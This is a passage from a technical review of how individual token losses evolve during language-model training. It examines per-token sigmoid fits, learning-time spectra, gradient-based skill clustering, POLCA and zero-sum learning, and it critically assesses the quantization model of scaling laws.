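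They split the tokens into seven categories to check whether different kinds of text have different pulses. The median drop in each category was within 5% of the overall median of 0.815. The median sharpness varied more, from 16% below the overall median (English knowledge text) to 14% above it (code). They also compared each category's average pulse with the overall average using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two curves have the same shape, even if their heights differ. Every category scored at least 0.999.

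A typical drop in loss is smaller than a reader might expect from the word "learned". For half of the tokens, the fitted drop is at most 0.815. If the losses are in nats, as is usual in training software, a drop of 0.815 multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.3, for example from 10% to 23%.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on small networks without experts, each with 19 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. They tested four combinations of three training data mixtures and two tokenizers. The $R^2$ between the rebuilt slope and the real one, which is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, was between 0.955 and 0.988. The agreement is therefore unlikely to depend on the mixture-of-experts design or on one company's choice of text.

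However, $R^2$ is not very sensitive to errors in the part of the curve that determines the scaling exponent. Suppose the slope halves between each of ten measurements, from 1 down to 0.002. A reconstruction that is exact at the first three points and twice the true value at the other seven still has an $R^2$ of 0.978, because the errors in the tail are tiny compared with the early slopes. Comparing the logarithms of the slopes, or the exponents fitted to them, would be a stricter test.

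### The tokens that come late

If learning times reflect what is needed to predict a token, they should vary with properties of the text. Wang and colleagues compared the average learning time on the step axis for tokens grouped in three ways.

The network learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics and knowledge text, and then those from reasoning, question answering and code. All of these types were mixed together throughout training, so the sequence was not caused by the order in which the network saw them. The network learned Chinese tokens slightly later than English ones, which Wang and colleagues suggest could be due to the tokenizer or the balance of the corpus.

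The centre of the main drop came earlier for frequent tokens than for rare ones, with only small local exceptions. Chang and colleagues had found the same pattern with their halfway-point definition of learning time, so the effect of frequency probably doesn't come from that definition alone.

For the third grouping, Wang and colleagues measured how much preceding text a token needs, defined as the shortest context that recovers 90% of the network's predictive performance with the full context. Tokens that need longer contexts had later learning times, and the trend continued to contexts of more than 256 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had observed this pattern in averages over positions, and this result extends it to single tokens.

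These properties overlap. A rare variable name in a program may also depend on a definition several hundred tokens earlier, so code could be late because of its vocabulary, its long dependencies or something else about programming. Separate averages for each property can't distinguish these possibilities. One could compare code and prose tokens that match in frequency and in the length of context they need, to see whether the code still comes later.

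### Where a long tail could come from

Wang and colleagues argue that the spectrum should have a long tail. Language contains regularities at many levels, from common word pairs to elaborate constructions. Suppose each level has $b$ times as many regularities as the level below it, and each regularity is used $q$ times less often and takes $s$ times as long to learn. A token becomes easy to predict once the network has learned the last of the regularities that the token depends on.

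They infer the long tail from the number of regularities at each level. But the number of regularities at a level and how often they are used together determine the share of tokens that depend on that level. That share changes by a factor of $b/q$ from one level to the next.

Let $b = 3$ and $q = s = 4$, and suppose each token's learning time depends on a single regularity. Each level then accounts for three quarters as many tokens as the one below and takes four times as long to learn. Every fourfold increase in training reduces the share of unlearned tokens to three quarters of its previous value, so this share follows a power law with exponent $\log(4/3)/\log 4 \approx 0.21$.

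This is the quantization model's exponent $a/(a+1)$ in another form. If the number of regularities grows geometrically with each level while their use falls geometrically, their use frequencies follow a power law, and setting $s = q$ makes learning time inversely proportional to frequency. The levels give a reason why frequencies would follow a power law, which Michaud and colleagues had assumed. But nobody has yet measured $b$, $q$ or $s$ for real text, so the argument makes the tail plausible without predicting its exponent. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* proves that sharp transitions can add up to a power law in a solvable hierarchical model, so the mechanism is at least possible.

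### How much of the agreement was guaranteed

The average of the fitted sigmoids must be close to the measured average if the individual fits are good, but it can also be close if the fits are poor and their errors cancel out. For example, if the fits to a million tokens were each off by about 1 bit at every checkpoint, in independent directions, the two averages would differ by only about 0.001 bits. Agreement between the averages rules out a large error shared by most tokens, but it can't show that individual tokens follow sigmoids.

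Rebuilding the slope from the shared pulse may be less demanding than it seems, even though it discards each token's sharpness and drop size. If the pulses are narrow compared with the spread of learning times, their shape hardly matters, as the invented table shows. Replacing the bell-shaped pulse with a rectangle of similar width would change the rebuilt tail very little. The spectrum would then mostly determine the total, even if every token's pulse had a different shape.

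As in the arithmetic task, the reconstruction describes the aggregate curve rather than predicting it. A prediction would need the learning times from another source, such as another training run or the statistics of the text.

The reconstruction could still have failed, because the spectrum counts every token equally, regardless of how much its loss falls. This works only if early and late tokens have the same average drop. Suppose that the 12 tokens learned in intervals 2 and 3 of the table improved by 2 bits each and the eight later ones by 7 bits each. The average drop would still be 4 bits, so the reconstruction would attribute 2.4 bits of the fall in the mean to the first 12 tokens, when their real contribution would be 1.2 bits. The close match that Wang and colleagues found is therefore evidence that, in text, the average drop size does not change much with learning time. This removes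 one of the complications that the quantization model had to allow for.

The convolution only requires the average pulse to be the same at every learning time, so the match is not evidence that all tokens are learned in the same way. If the loss dropped abruptly on half of the tokens in each group and declined slowly on the other half, every group would have the same average pulse, although hardly any token would resemble it.

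The cosine similarities have this weakness too. They compare averages over seven kinds of text, each containing both early and late tokens, so high similarity doesn't show that early and late pulses are alike. A cosine of 0.999 is still a close match. For two sigmoid-type pulses, it means that their widths differ by about 7%. If one were twice as wide as the other, the cosine would be 0.91.

The definition also leaves open whether the pulses come from the raw losses or from the fitted curves. If they come from the fitted curves, each pulse is bell-shaped by construction, and only the widths and heights can vary.

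Comparing tokens grouped by learning time is more relevant. Wang and colleagues did this with 40 groups on the step axis, and the plotted pulses look alike. But they report no measure of similarity for these groups, such as the cosine or singular values they computed for the arithmetic task.

### Steps or multiples of steps

The sigmoid formula uses the position on the axis, not its logarithm, so claiming that all tokens share one pulse also means claiming that late tokens are learned far more suddenly, relative to the training so far, than early ones. A drop with a sharpness of 0.3 per thousand steps always takes about 14,600 steps to go from 10% to 90%. For a token learned at step 50,000, the step count grows by a factor of 1.34 over that span. For a token learned at step 500,000, it grows by a factor of only 1.03.

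In Nam and colleagues' model, by contrast, pulses widen in proportion to learning time, so they would have the same shape only on a logarithmic axis. If the frequency mechanism and the shared pulse are both right, something must keep rare skills from taking proportionally longer once they begin to improve.

The comparison between types of text gives Wang and colleagues some support here. Code had the latest average learning time but also the sharpest drops. If pulses widened in proportion to learning time, code would probably have some of the broadest. But this evidence is weak, because it rests on only seven medians and the types of text differ in other ways. A plot of sharpness against learning time for single tokens of real text would be much better evidence, but Wang and colleagues show such a plot only for arithmetic.

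The aggregate curve can't show whether pulses widen in proportion to their learning times or keep a constant width, because both produce the same exponent if the spectrum is a power law.

The overall median sharpness was 0.313, which corresponds to a width of 14 units, but Wang and colleagues don't state what the unit is. A reader therefore can't tell whether a typical drop takes up a small part of training or most of it.

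### Flat, rising and unfinished curves

Many tokens in ordinary text never have a clear drop, because they are easy from the start or remain unpredictable. A fit to a flat, noisy curve still returns a learning time, but it depends mostly on where the noise happened to dip. Wang and colleagues label some of their example tokens "unlearned", but their definition of the spectrum includes every token in the test set. In their arithmetic task, which compared two training mixtures, only 5,955 of 10,000 examples had a learning time within the observed range in both runs. The same share for real text would show how much of the spectrum describes actual drops.

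$\Delta_i$ is negative for tokens whose loss rises, so the shared pulse mixes improvement with deterioration. If 80 tokens improve by 4 bits and 20 get worse by 1 bit, the average drop is 3 bits. The reconstruction assigns a 3-bit improvement to all 100 tokens, including the 20 that got worse. The total is still correct if the mix is the same at all learning times.

Drops near the ends of training cause a different problem. Suppose a token's loss has just begun to fall when training stops, with a sharpness of 0.3 per unit. A drop of 1 bit centred 10 units after the end and a drop of 10 bits centred 18 units after the end both produce a fall of about 0.05 bits by the last checkpoint. The two are too similar in the data to tell apart, so the fitted learning time is little more than a guess. The data constrain the fits least at the late end of the spectrum, which matters most for forecasting.

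### Sigmoids against other curves

Wang and colleagues describe sigmoids as an accurate fit to single tokens and reject the idea that each token follows its own power law. But they don't report comparing sigmoids with power laws, exponentials or curves with several drops fitted to the same tokens. Their largest set of examples contains 50 tokens chosen for having a strong signal, five from each tenth of the range of learning times. These examples show that localised drops occur at all stages of training, but not how common they are.

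A good sigmoid fit does not rule out exponential decay, because a sigmoid falls exponentially well past its centre. If the fitted learning time lies before the first checkpoint and the fitted drop is large enough, the visible part of the curve is almost exactly an exponential. When the centre is $5/\lambda$ before the first checkpoint, the sigmoid and the exponential differ by less than 1% of the visible drop. Limits on the fitted parameters could prevent such a fit, so one would need to know which limits the fitting program uses.

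Noise could create apparent drops too. Suppose every token followed the same smooth power law, with large random fluctuations from checkpoint to checkpoint. The best-fitting sigmoids would tend to centre on the larger fluctuations, which occur at different times for different tokens. Aligning the curves at these centres and averaging them would produce an apparent shared drop, because the fit places each centre where losses are high before it and low after it. Without the noise, all the tokens would receive the same learning time, and the spectrum would be a single spike.

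Wang and colleagues found similar timing across three runs with different seeds, which makes it less likely that the timing reflects random fluctuations, since these would not recur at the same points. They also take the similarity as evidence that the power law does not come from the overall dynamics of training. But changing the seed does not change the optimiser, the step-size schedule or the network's output function, and any of these could affect when tokens are learned, or how slowly their losses fall, in the same way in every run.

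*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports quite different token curves for OLMo-2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on several different amounts of data. The loss curves of single tokens varied widely and were often noisy. They had no obvious formula in common, though power laws approximated a substantial fraction of them well. A clean power law appeared only in averages over enough tokens, and the error of the fit shrank quickly as more tokens were included.

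The two accounts agree that the aggregate curve is more regular than its parts, but disagree about whether the parts have a common shape and whether a power law reasonably describes many of them. Noise may explain some of the disagreement, since a broad sigmoid and a power law could both closely fit the same uneven downward curve. The choice of checkpoints could also matter. Measurements taken mostly after a token's main drop trace a slowly flattening tail, which a power law with a floor can fit easily.

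The improvement from averaging more tokens does not show whether each token's loss drops in a single step or follows the total curve. Suppose that each token's loss drops once, from 1 to 0, and that 10% of tokens have yet to drop. The average of a random sample would typically be off by about 9% of its value with 1,000 tokens and about 1% with 100,000. If all tokens instead followed the total with independent noise, the error would shrink at the same rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tokens.

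A direct comparison would fit several formulas to each token in one training run and then test them on the same token in another run with a different seed. A sigmoid has four free parameters and a power law with a floor has three, so the sigmoid has an advantage on the data used for fitting. On the second run, the extra flexibility helps only if it captures a pattern that appears in both runs. The comparison should include a flat line as one of the formulas, for tokens that never improve, and report the share of tokens each formula describes best.

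As a second check, researchers could generate a million artificial token loss curves that follow power laws, add noise like that in real losses, and fit them with the same procedure. If the fits produced a long-tailed spectrum and a narrow shared pulse, finding those two results in real curves would not be evidence of stepwise learning. Otherwise, the case for separate drops would be much stronger. Wang and colleagues say they have released the loss curves of a million tokens and their fitting code, which would be enough for this check and for comparing formulas within a single run.

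## Grouping tokens by the skill they share

A token's learning time records when its loss fell, but not what the network learned. Tokens with similar curves may depend on different skills. If the learning times of a million tokens spread evenly over 100 checkpoints, about 10,000 tokens fall into each interval, and a network might well learn several skills in that time. A single token may also need more than one skill. To produce the 2 in 346 + 278 = 624, a network must add 4 and 7 and also carry a 1 from the units. Without the carry, it would answer 1. The loss on that token could fall once when the network learns to add digits and again when it learns to carry. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) describe both problems in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They and several other groups have tried to find shared skills by looking at the network's parameters and internal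 activity as well as its loss.

### Clustering tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues call their method Quanta Discovery from Gradients. The gradient of the loss on one token lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. If a network uses the same module to predict two tokens, the parameters in that module should have similar, non-zero entries in both gradients. If it uses different modules, the non-zero entries should hardly overlap.

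The method starts by computing the gradient $g_i$ for each token $i$ and dividing it by its length, which gives $\hat g_i$. Tokens that the network already predicts well have small gradients, and this step keeps only their direction. For every pair of tokens, it then computes the cosine between the two gradients and turns it into an angular similarity:

$$c_{ij} = \hat g_i\cdot\hat g_j, \qquad s_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos c_{ij}}{\pi}.$$

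The similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. The last step, spectral clustering, treats the tokens as points joined by links of strength $s_{ij}$ and looks for groups with strong links inside and weaker links between them. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities to give each token a short list of coordinates, then sorts the tokens into a number of clusters the researcher chose in advance.

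Michaud and colleagues applied this method to 10,000 tokens from The Pile, using the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters. Computing the similarities for about 50 million pairs of tokens took a few hours on one A100. They left out the gradients of the embedding parameters, which may reflect the input and output words more than the computation in between.

They used only tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning that it gave the correct token a probability of at least 90%. If a model predicts a token badly, it may have no mechanism for predicting it that a gradient could identify. They also suspected that easy tokens were more likely to be monogenic. They excluded tokens that the model could copy from an earlier repetition in the text, because these were very common and the method had trouble grouping them.

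With 400 clusters, many but not all made sense to a human reader. In one, the model continues a numerical sequence, and the correct tokens are different numbers. In most of the others, all the examples have the same next token, usually for a recognisable reason. A second test used a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One cluster consisted of "time" after "Once upon a", another of commas after opening phrases such as "A few moments later", and another of nouns that had already appeared in the story.

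The clustered tokens are so easy to predict that they add almost nothing to the aggregate loss, so the clusters cover only part of what a scaling curve measures. The method also puts each token in exactly one cluster, as if every token were monogenic, meaning that predicting it depends on a single skill.

### What the cluster sizes can show

If each cluster corresponds to a quantum, its size is an estimate of how often the model uses that quantum. We can therefore use cluster sizes to test the assumption that these frequencies follow a power law. The Pythia models had a parameter exponent of 0.083, so the use frequency of the $k$th quantum should be proportional to $k^{-1.083}$. On logarithmic axes, a plot of cluster size against rank should then have a slope of about $-1.08$.

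The plot depends on the number of clusters, and nobody knows the right number for ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues therefore drew the plot for many numbers of clusters and measured the slope of the envelope, the outer edge of the curves taken together. The slope was about $-1.24$ between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that the result was very roughly compatible with their theory.

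With an uncertainty of 0.2, the true slope could be anywhere from $-1.04$ to $-1.44$, which means a scaling exponent between 0.04 and 0.44. Ten times as many parameters would cut the reducible loss by about 9% if the exponent were 0.04 and by about 64% if it were 0.44. The measured 0.083 lies in this range, but so would almost any plausible exponent for a language model, so the test could hardly have failed.

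The error may be larger still. Michaud and colleagues also ran the method on a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the slope to $-1.4$. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average than gradients from different subtasks, but the cluster sizes gave a slope of about $-1.1$, which would suggest an exponent of 0.1 instead of the true 0.4. An error of 0.3 in either direction would widen the range for the Pythia model to between $-0.06$ and 0.54. The lower end is impossible for an infinite list of quanta, because their frequencies would add up to infinity.

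The figure of 0.2 comes from a simulation in which each subtask has a typical gradient and each token's gradient is a noisy copy of it. The simulation best reproduced the shape of the Pythia curves with 1,000 dimensions and noise that had twice the standard deviation of the signal. With these settings, two tokens from the same subtask have a cosine of only about 0.2, while the cosine for unrelated tokens is near zero. This similarity is so weak that small groups are hard to distinguish from chance.

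The test also relies on small groups. If use frequencies followed $k^{-1.083}$ indefinitely, the hundredth quantum would account for about 5 of the 10,000 tokens and the thousandth for about half a token. A cluster can't contain half a token, so the measured slope at these ranks must partly reflect how the algorithm divides up the remaining tokens. For the thousandth quantum to have 100 tokens, the sample would need about 2.2 million, far too many for a table of all pairs.

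Word frequencies could also explain the result. In most clusters, the next token is always the same, and word counts follow Zipf's law with a slope near $-1$. Grouping tokens only by the word to be predicted would probably also produce sizes close to a power law, whether or not quanta exist. A stricter test would compare the slopes from the two grouping methods on the same tokens.

### Splitting a token's loss by direction

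Kangaslahti and colleagues allow a token to belong to several groups. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), splits each token's loss curve into several curves, one for each of a set of directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to the parameters. If learning to add digits moves the parameters in one direction and learning to carry moves them in another, the two improvements should show up in different curves.

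They choose the directions using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss surface curves. At each of a series of checkpoints during training, they add the direction of strongest curvature at right angles to all those already in the set. They expect directions of high curvature to be meaningful because the gradients of different examples vary most along them.

The next step is to divide up the change in each token's loss. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the parameters move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, and the loss on token $x$ changes by approximately

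$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

Each term is the slope of the token's loss along direction $b$ multiplied by the distance the network moved in that direction. Suppose the network moves 0.1 units along each of two directions, and a token's slopes are $-2$ and 0.5. Moving along the first direction lowers the token's loss by 0.2, and moving along the second raises it by 0.05. POLCA adds a small correction for curvature and sums the terms for each direction over training. This gives one curve per token and direction, which Kangaslahti and colleagues call the projected loss.

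The method discards any direction along which the average projected loss rises over training, since such directions probably reflect oscillation. For each remaining direction, it also drops the tokens whose own projected loss rises. It then clusters the remaining tokens' projected loss curves with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups, leaves outliers ungrouped and does not need the number of clusters in advance. Because every direction has its own clustering, the same token can be grouped with other carries along one direction and with other tens digits along another.

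The split by tokens is exact, but this one is approximate. The formula holds only for small steps. The main experiment also uses only 50 directions in a space with 9 million dimensions, so some of the change in loss belongs to none of them. The curves also depend on the choice of directions. A different set of 50 perpendicular directions in the same 50-dimensional space would give nearly the same total for each token but divide it differently. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice as an open question and acknowledge that one direction could mix several concepts.

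### Carrying in addition, and grammar in English

In the main experiment, a three-layer transformer learned to add two three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked its loss on 5,000 answer digits, knowing each digit's position in the answer and whether a carry reached it.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions, because the network learns the four positions at visibly different times. It did not recover carrying. In the cluster with the largest share of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one. That is about what a random selection would give, since a carry reaches the tens digit in 45% of random sums and the hundreds digit in 49.5%. POLCA produced a cluster in which 97% of the digits involved a carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the clustering with several other kinds of curves:

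| Curves that they clustered | Share of carries in the best cluster | Clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA, Hessian directions from shuffled checkpoints | 86% | 30% |
| POLCA, Hessian directions | 97% | 36% |

Chance does not explain the 97%, even though it comes from the best of many clusters. Each cluster had at least 150 digits, and the share of carries in random groups of that size would typically vary by only about four percentage points. The best cluster also contained 74% of the carries that the algorithm had not set aside as outliers. However, the researchers tuned the clustering settings on this task and chose Hessian directions partly because they worked best on it, so an untuned result might be less clear. They also needed labels to identify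 the best cluster, and ordinary text has no such labels.

Because 50 random directions can also separate carries with 90% purity, separating them with Hessian directions is not evidence that each direction corresponds to a skill. Splitting a token's loss in almost any way may add enough information about its gradients to tell carries apart.

Hessian directions have a clearer advantage in the last column. A cluster counts as having a hidden breakthrough if the sharpest bend in its tokens' curves comes, on average, after step 1,000, by which point the mean loss has levelled off. But every curve has a sharpest bend, even one that falls gradually. For a falling curve, the formula as printed also picks the point where the fall levels off, not where it starts. The column therefore shows that POLCA finds more activity late in training, but not that the changes are sudden.

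For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They discarded four of their 30 initial directions, and 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster, either for the predicted token or for one of the three tokens before it. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated appositives (such as "a doctor" in "my brother, a doctor, agreed") from similar noun phrases in lists, and the two groups' curves moved in opposite directions. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only one fairly simple skill, completing nouns that the tokenizer had cut into pieces.

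These results are harder to assess than the ones for addition. Nouns and punctuation make up a large share of any encyclopedia, so some random groups of tokens would also receive simple labels. Applying the same labelling rule to random groups would show how many. The average direction also raised the loss on 53% of the tokens, and the researchers then dropped those tokens. Many of these increases may be tiny. But in the quantization model, a new quantum lowers the loss on the samples that use it and doesn't affect the rest, so a direction that raises the loss on about half the tokens is not a good match for a single quantum.

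### Grouping by internal mechanism

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) returned to the small Pythia model to study what happens inside it on each cluster. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are usually easier for people to interpret than single neurons. The researchers clustered tokens by gradients, by internal activity or by the estimated effect of each component on the prediction. For gradient clustering, they compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers and used a simpler algorithm, which let them handle 100,000 tokens instead of 10,000. For each cluster, they then traced the circuit of features that contributed most to the model's predictions.

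Some clusters that looked like one skill turned out to combine several. In one, the next token was always the "to" before a verb. The model had one mechanism for phrases such as "They were excited to" and another for phrases such as "They asked us to", where an object comes before the "to". Another cluster, of tokens that continue a sequence, combined general features for "the next item" with narrow ones for particular repeated patterns. The size of such a cluster would overstate how often the model uses each mechanism in it.

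Besides gradients, covariances can measure how a network responds to a token. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) sampled many slightly altered versions of a network's parameters. For each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens, they computed the covariance between a quantity tied to that head and the loss on the token. They did this for 780,000 tokens with a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, then searched for groups of tokens with few links to tokens outside the group, and found 510 interpretable clusters. Full stops in decimal numbers fell into a different cluster from full stops that end a statement, and asterisks for multiplication were separate from asterisks that mark emphasis. The clusters therefore reflect more than the identity of the next token. They also stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But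 a cluster's size doesn't show how often its skill is used, because the sample contained 60,000 tokens from each of 13 kinds of text, however common each kind is in the full collection.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, replaced clusters with a dictionary of shared components, or atoms, and represented each example's gradient as a sum of a few of them. The examples were 5,000 instruction-response pairs used to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The clearest atoms corresponded to kinds of task, such as grammar correction or simple arithmetic, rather than to topics. But only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, where coherence is the average cosine between the gradients of the 20 examples that use the atom most. Rosser describes most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures.

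The frequency of skills is easier to measure on a small task. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a transformer on 300 examples to turn digits into English number names. They estimated how much each stretch of training reduced the loss on each predicted word, then approximated the results with a sum of factors. Each factor has a yes-or-no list of the predictions it affects and a curve showing when in training it acts. The share of predictions a factor affects is an estimate of how often it is used. Factors that acted later in training tended to be used less often, which agrees with the quantization model.

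The number of factors depends on when the procedure stops. Minniti and colleagues obtained 13 by stopping once the next factor would explain less than 3% of the original squared error, and 22 in a finer version. With so few factors from one narrow task, we can't tell whether their frequencies follow a power law. The method also required yes-or-no lists, so the lists aren't evidence that the network uses its skills in an all-or-nothing way.

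### How to check a grouping

Most people can find something in common among a cluster of similar sentences, so inspection alone is weak evidence. Data with known labels, such as parity and addition problems, provides a better test. Researchers should then report how pure a cluster is and how much of the skill it captures, since a cluster with a single token is always pure. They should also compare the method with a simple alternative, such as grouping tokens by the correct next token.

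If a cluster reflects a real skill, its tokens should mostly stay together when the number of clusters changes. Spectral clustering always returns the requested number, so if a model has 2,000 skills and the researcher asks for 400 clusters, many of them must combine different skills. Methods that set the number automatically have other settings with similar effects. When Rosser lowered the penalty that keeps atoms sparse from 0.1 to 0.01, the typical atom grew from about 100 examples to about 2,500, and at a penalty of 1 the atoms disappeared. Stable clusters could still be wrong, because groups based on the next token alone would also be stable. Repeating the analysis on networks trained with different seeds would show whether the groups depend on one training run, a check that Minniti and colleagues say their method still needs.

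Ablation tests whether the network really uses the mechanism that a grouping suggests. Marks and colleagues keep a proposed circuit and replace everything outside it with average values. If $m$ is the score on a task, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. They also remove the circuit and keep the rest, which should bring the score down to about zero on this scale. For the agreement of verbs with their subjects, circuits with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. These were tasks that the researchers had chosen in advance, and they call the evaluation of automatically found clusters an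 important open problem. For such a cluster, removing its circuit should raise the loss on new tokens of the same kind and leave most other tokens unaffected.

Rosser changed the model's weights along an atom instead of removing a part. One atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, though the atom's coherence was only 0.10. An atom for yes-or-no answers had a coherence of 0.65 but raised the share of those answers only from 39% to 51%. Similar gradients are therefore a poor guide to how strongly an atom controls behaviour. Changing the weights in the opposite direction reduced both behaviours to zero, but this is weaker evidence because a large enough change can damage a model in general.

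Token loss curves can also be used to check clusters found from a finished model. If the tokens in a cluster depend on one quantum, their losses should drop at about the same point in training. This is an independent test of clusters from Quanta Discovery from Gradients, which does not use learning times. A fair test compares them with tokens of similar frequency from other clusters, because frequent tokens tend to be learned early whatever skill they need. POLCA can't be tested this way on the same run because it groups tokens by when they improve.

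## Whether the parts are learned independently

If a researcher sorts the test tokens into groups that each depend on one skill, the aggregate loss is exactly the weighted average of the group losses, as it is for any grouping. Each group's curve shows the separate effect of learning one skill only if the curve would have been the same whatever else the network learned, and the average is exact whether or not that is true.

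### A prerequisite that the average doesn't show

In a hypothetical test of two skills, adding single digits (A) and adding long numbers (B), half of the tokens need A and the other half need B. The loss on each half is 4 bits until the network learns the skill and zero afterwards. The network learns A at step 1,000, which lowers the mean loss from 4 bits to 2, and B at step 3,000, which lowers it to 0.

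Perhaps the network makes progress on both skills from the start, and B takes 3,000 steps regardless of A. Or perhaps A is a prerequisite, so that the network can't begin to learn B until it has learned A, and then needs another 2,000 steps. The loss curves are the same in both cases. The difference appears only when someone changes the training data (assuming that twice as many examples of A halve the time needed to learn it):

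| Training data | If the skills are independent | If B needs A |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | B at step 3,000, final mean 0 bits | B at step 3,000, final mean 0 bits |
| Twice as many examples of A | B at step 3,000, final mean 0 bits | B at step 2,500, final mean 0 bits |
| No examples of A | B at step 3,000, final mean 2 bits | B never, final mean 4 bits |

In the average, skills A and B each account for 2 bits of improvement. But if A is a prerequisite for B, leaving A out of training loses all 4 bits, and leaving B out loses 2. These losses add up to 6 bits, although there were only 4 to gain, so the group curves don't measure how much each skill contributes.

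The quantization model assumes the independent case, since the time needed to learn a quantum depends only on its own use frequency.

### Gains on some tokens, losses on others

Learning one thing can also make a network worse at another. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much of a model's improvement this cancels out. They trained six language models, with 14 million to 472 million parameters, for about 262,000 steps each. On log-log axes, the loss fell along a nearly straight line for the first 5,000 steps or so and then along a much flatter one. They call this bend "loss deceleration". In the smallest model, doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by about 11% before the bend and 0.9% after it.

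To find the cause, they compared the loss on each of $n$ tokens at step $t$ with its loss at step $2t$. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change for token $i$, then

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|, \qquad D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|}, \qquad |\Delta L| = M(1-D).$$

$M$ is the average size of the changes, ignoring sign. $D$, the destructive interference, is the share of the changes that cancels out. Suppose the losses on four tokens change by $-3$, $-2$, $+2$ and $+1$. The changes add up to $-2$ and their sizes add up to 8, so $M$ is $8/4 = 2$, $D$ is $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$, and the mean loss falls by $2/4 = 0.5$.

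Around the bend, $M$ fell from about 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make the mean loss improve 1.5 times more slowly. $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make it improve 10 times more slowly. When $D$ is 0.5, the network loses a third of a nat on some tokens for every nat it gains on others. When $D$ is 0.95, it loses 0.9 of a nat. Mircea and colleagues call this offsetting of gains by losses zero-sum learning.

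They trace it to the gradients of single tokens. If two tokens have gradients of opposite sign for some parameter, any small change to that parameter lowers the loss on one token and raises it on the other. They also computed $D$ for the gradients of each parameter, then averaged over parameters. Computing exact gradients for every token would have taken about 1,000 times as much compute, so they used an approximation. In models of up to 144 million parameters, they confirmed that the exact values behaved similarly and were higher. The gradients were already strongly opposed at the start of training, and the opposition peaked around the bend.

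They also checked whether the gradients predict how token losses change. After the bend, the actual changes in token losses from one update correlated almost perfectly with a straight-line approximation, so the updates are unlikely to have been so large that they overshot the best values for some tokens. The loss surface also became flatter along the direction of the updates, which is further evidence against overshooting.

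### What the cancellation can and can't explain

The formula $|\Delta L| = M(1-D)$ is an identity, so using it to explain the slowdown has the same problem as using the average over tokens. If the mean loss almost stops falling while the losses on individual tokens keep fluctuating, $D$ must be close to 1, whatever caused the slowdown. At a minimum of the mean loss, the token gradients sum to zero by definition.

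Cancellation can arise even when a network learns a single fact. In the earlier example of two continuations with true odds of 90 to 10, a better model has a higher loss on the rare one. If a model raises its probability for the common one from 0.5 to 0.9, $D$ is 0.47. If it raises it only from 0.85 to 0.9, $D$ is 0.88. The cancellation grows as the model approaches the true odds, although no two skills are in conflict. The measurements therefore show that most changes in token losses cancel late in training, but they don't show how much of this comes from one skill interfering with another.

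Mircea and colleagues also found less cancellation over longer intervals between checkpoints. Over a single step, $D$ on held-out text was close to its maximum well before the bend. They acknowledge that their gradient analysis covers single steps, while the improvement in loss builds up over many.

A researcher who has token losses from several seeds can separate some of these causes. Averaging each token's change over ten runs would shrink independent fluctuations by a factor of about 3, while increases that occur in every run would remain. Grouping tokens by the text that precedes them, rather than by the token that follows, would exclude the effect of learning the right odds. Moving closer to the true odds lowers the mean loss of such a group, so if the mean rises in every run, the network has become worse at that kind of prediction.

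Such a result would contradict the quantization model's assumption that a new quantum leaves the loss on all other samples unchanged. Skills could still be discrete, and token losses could still drop at different times. But the curve for a token would then show only the net effect of everything the network learned. Even a flat curve, like those of the stagnating tokens in the OPT models, could result from improvements and setbacks that cancel out.

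### The effect of model size

The larger models had a lower loss at the bend and generally improved faster afterwards. The table includes a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which had a different training setup and too few early checkpoints to measure cancellation.

| Parameters | Loss at the bend (nats) | Fall per doubling of steps after the bend | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 0.9% | 3.88 |
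| 144 million | 3.25 | 1.6% | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 2.4% | 2.80 |
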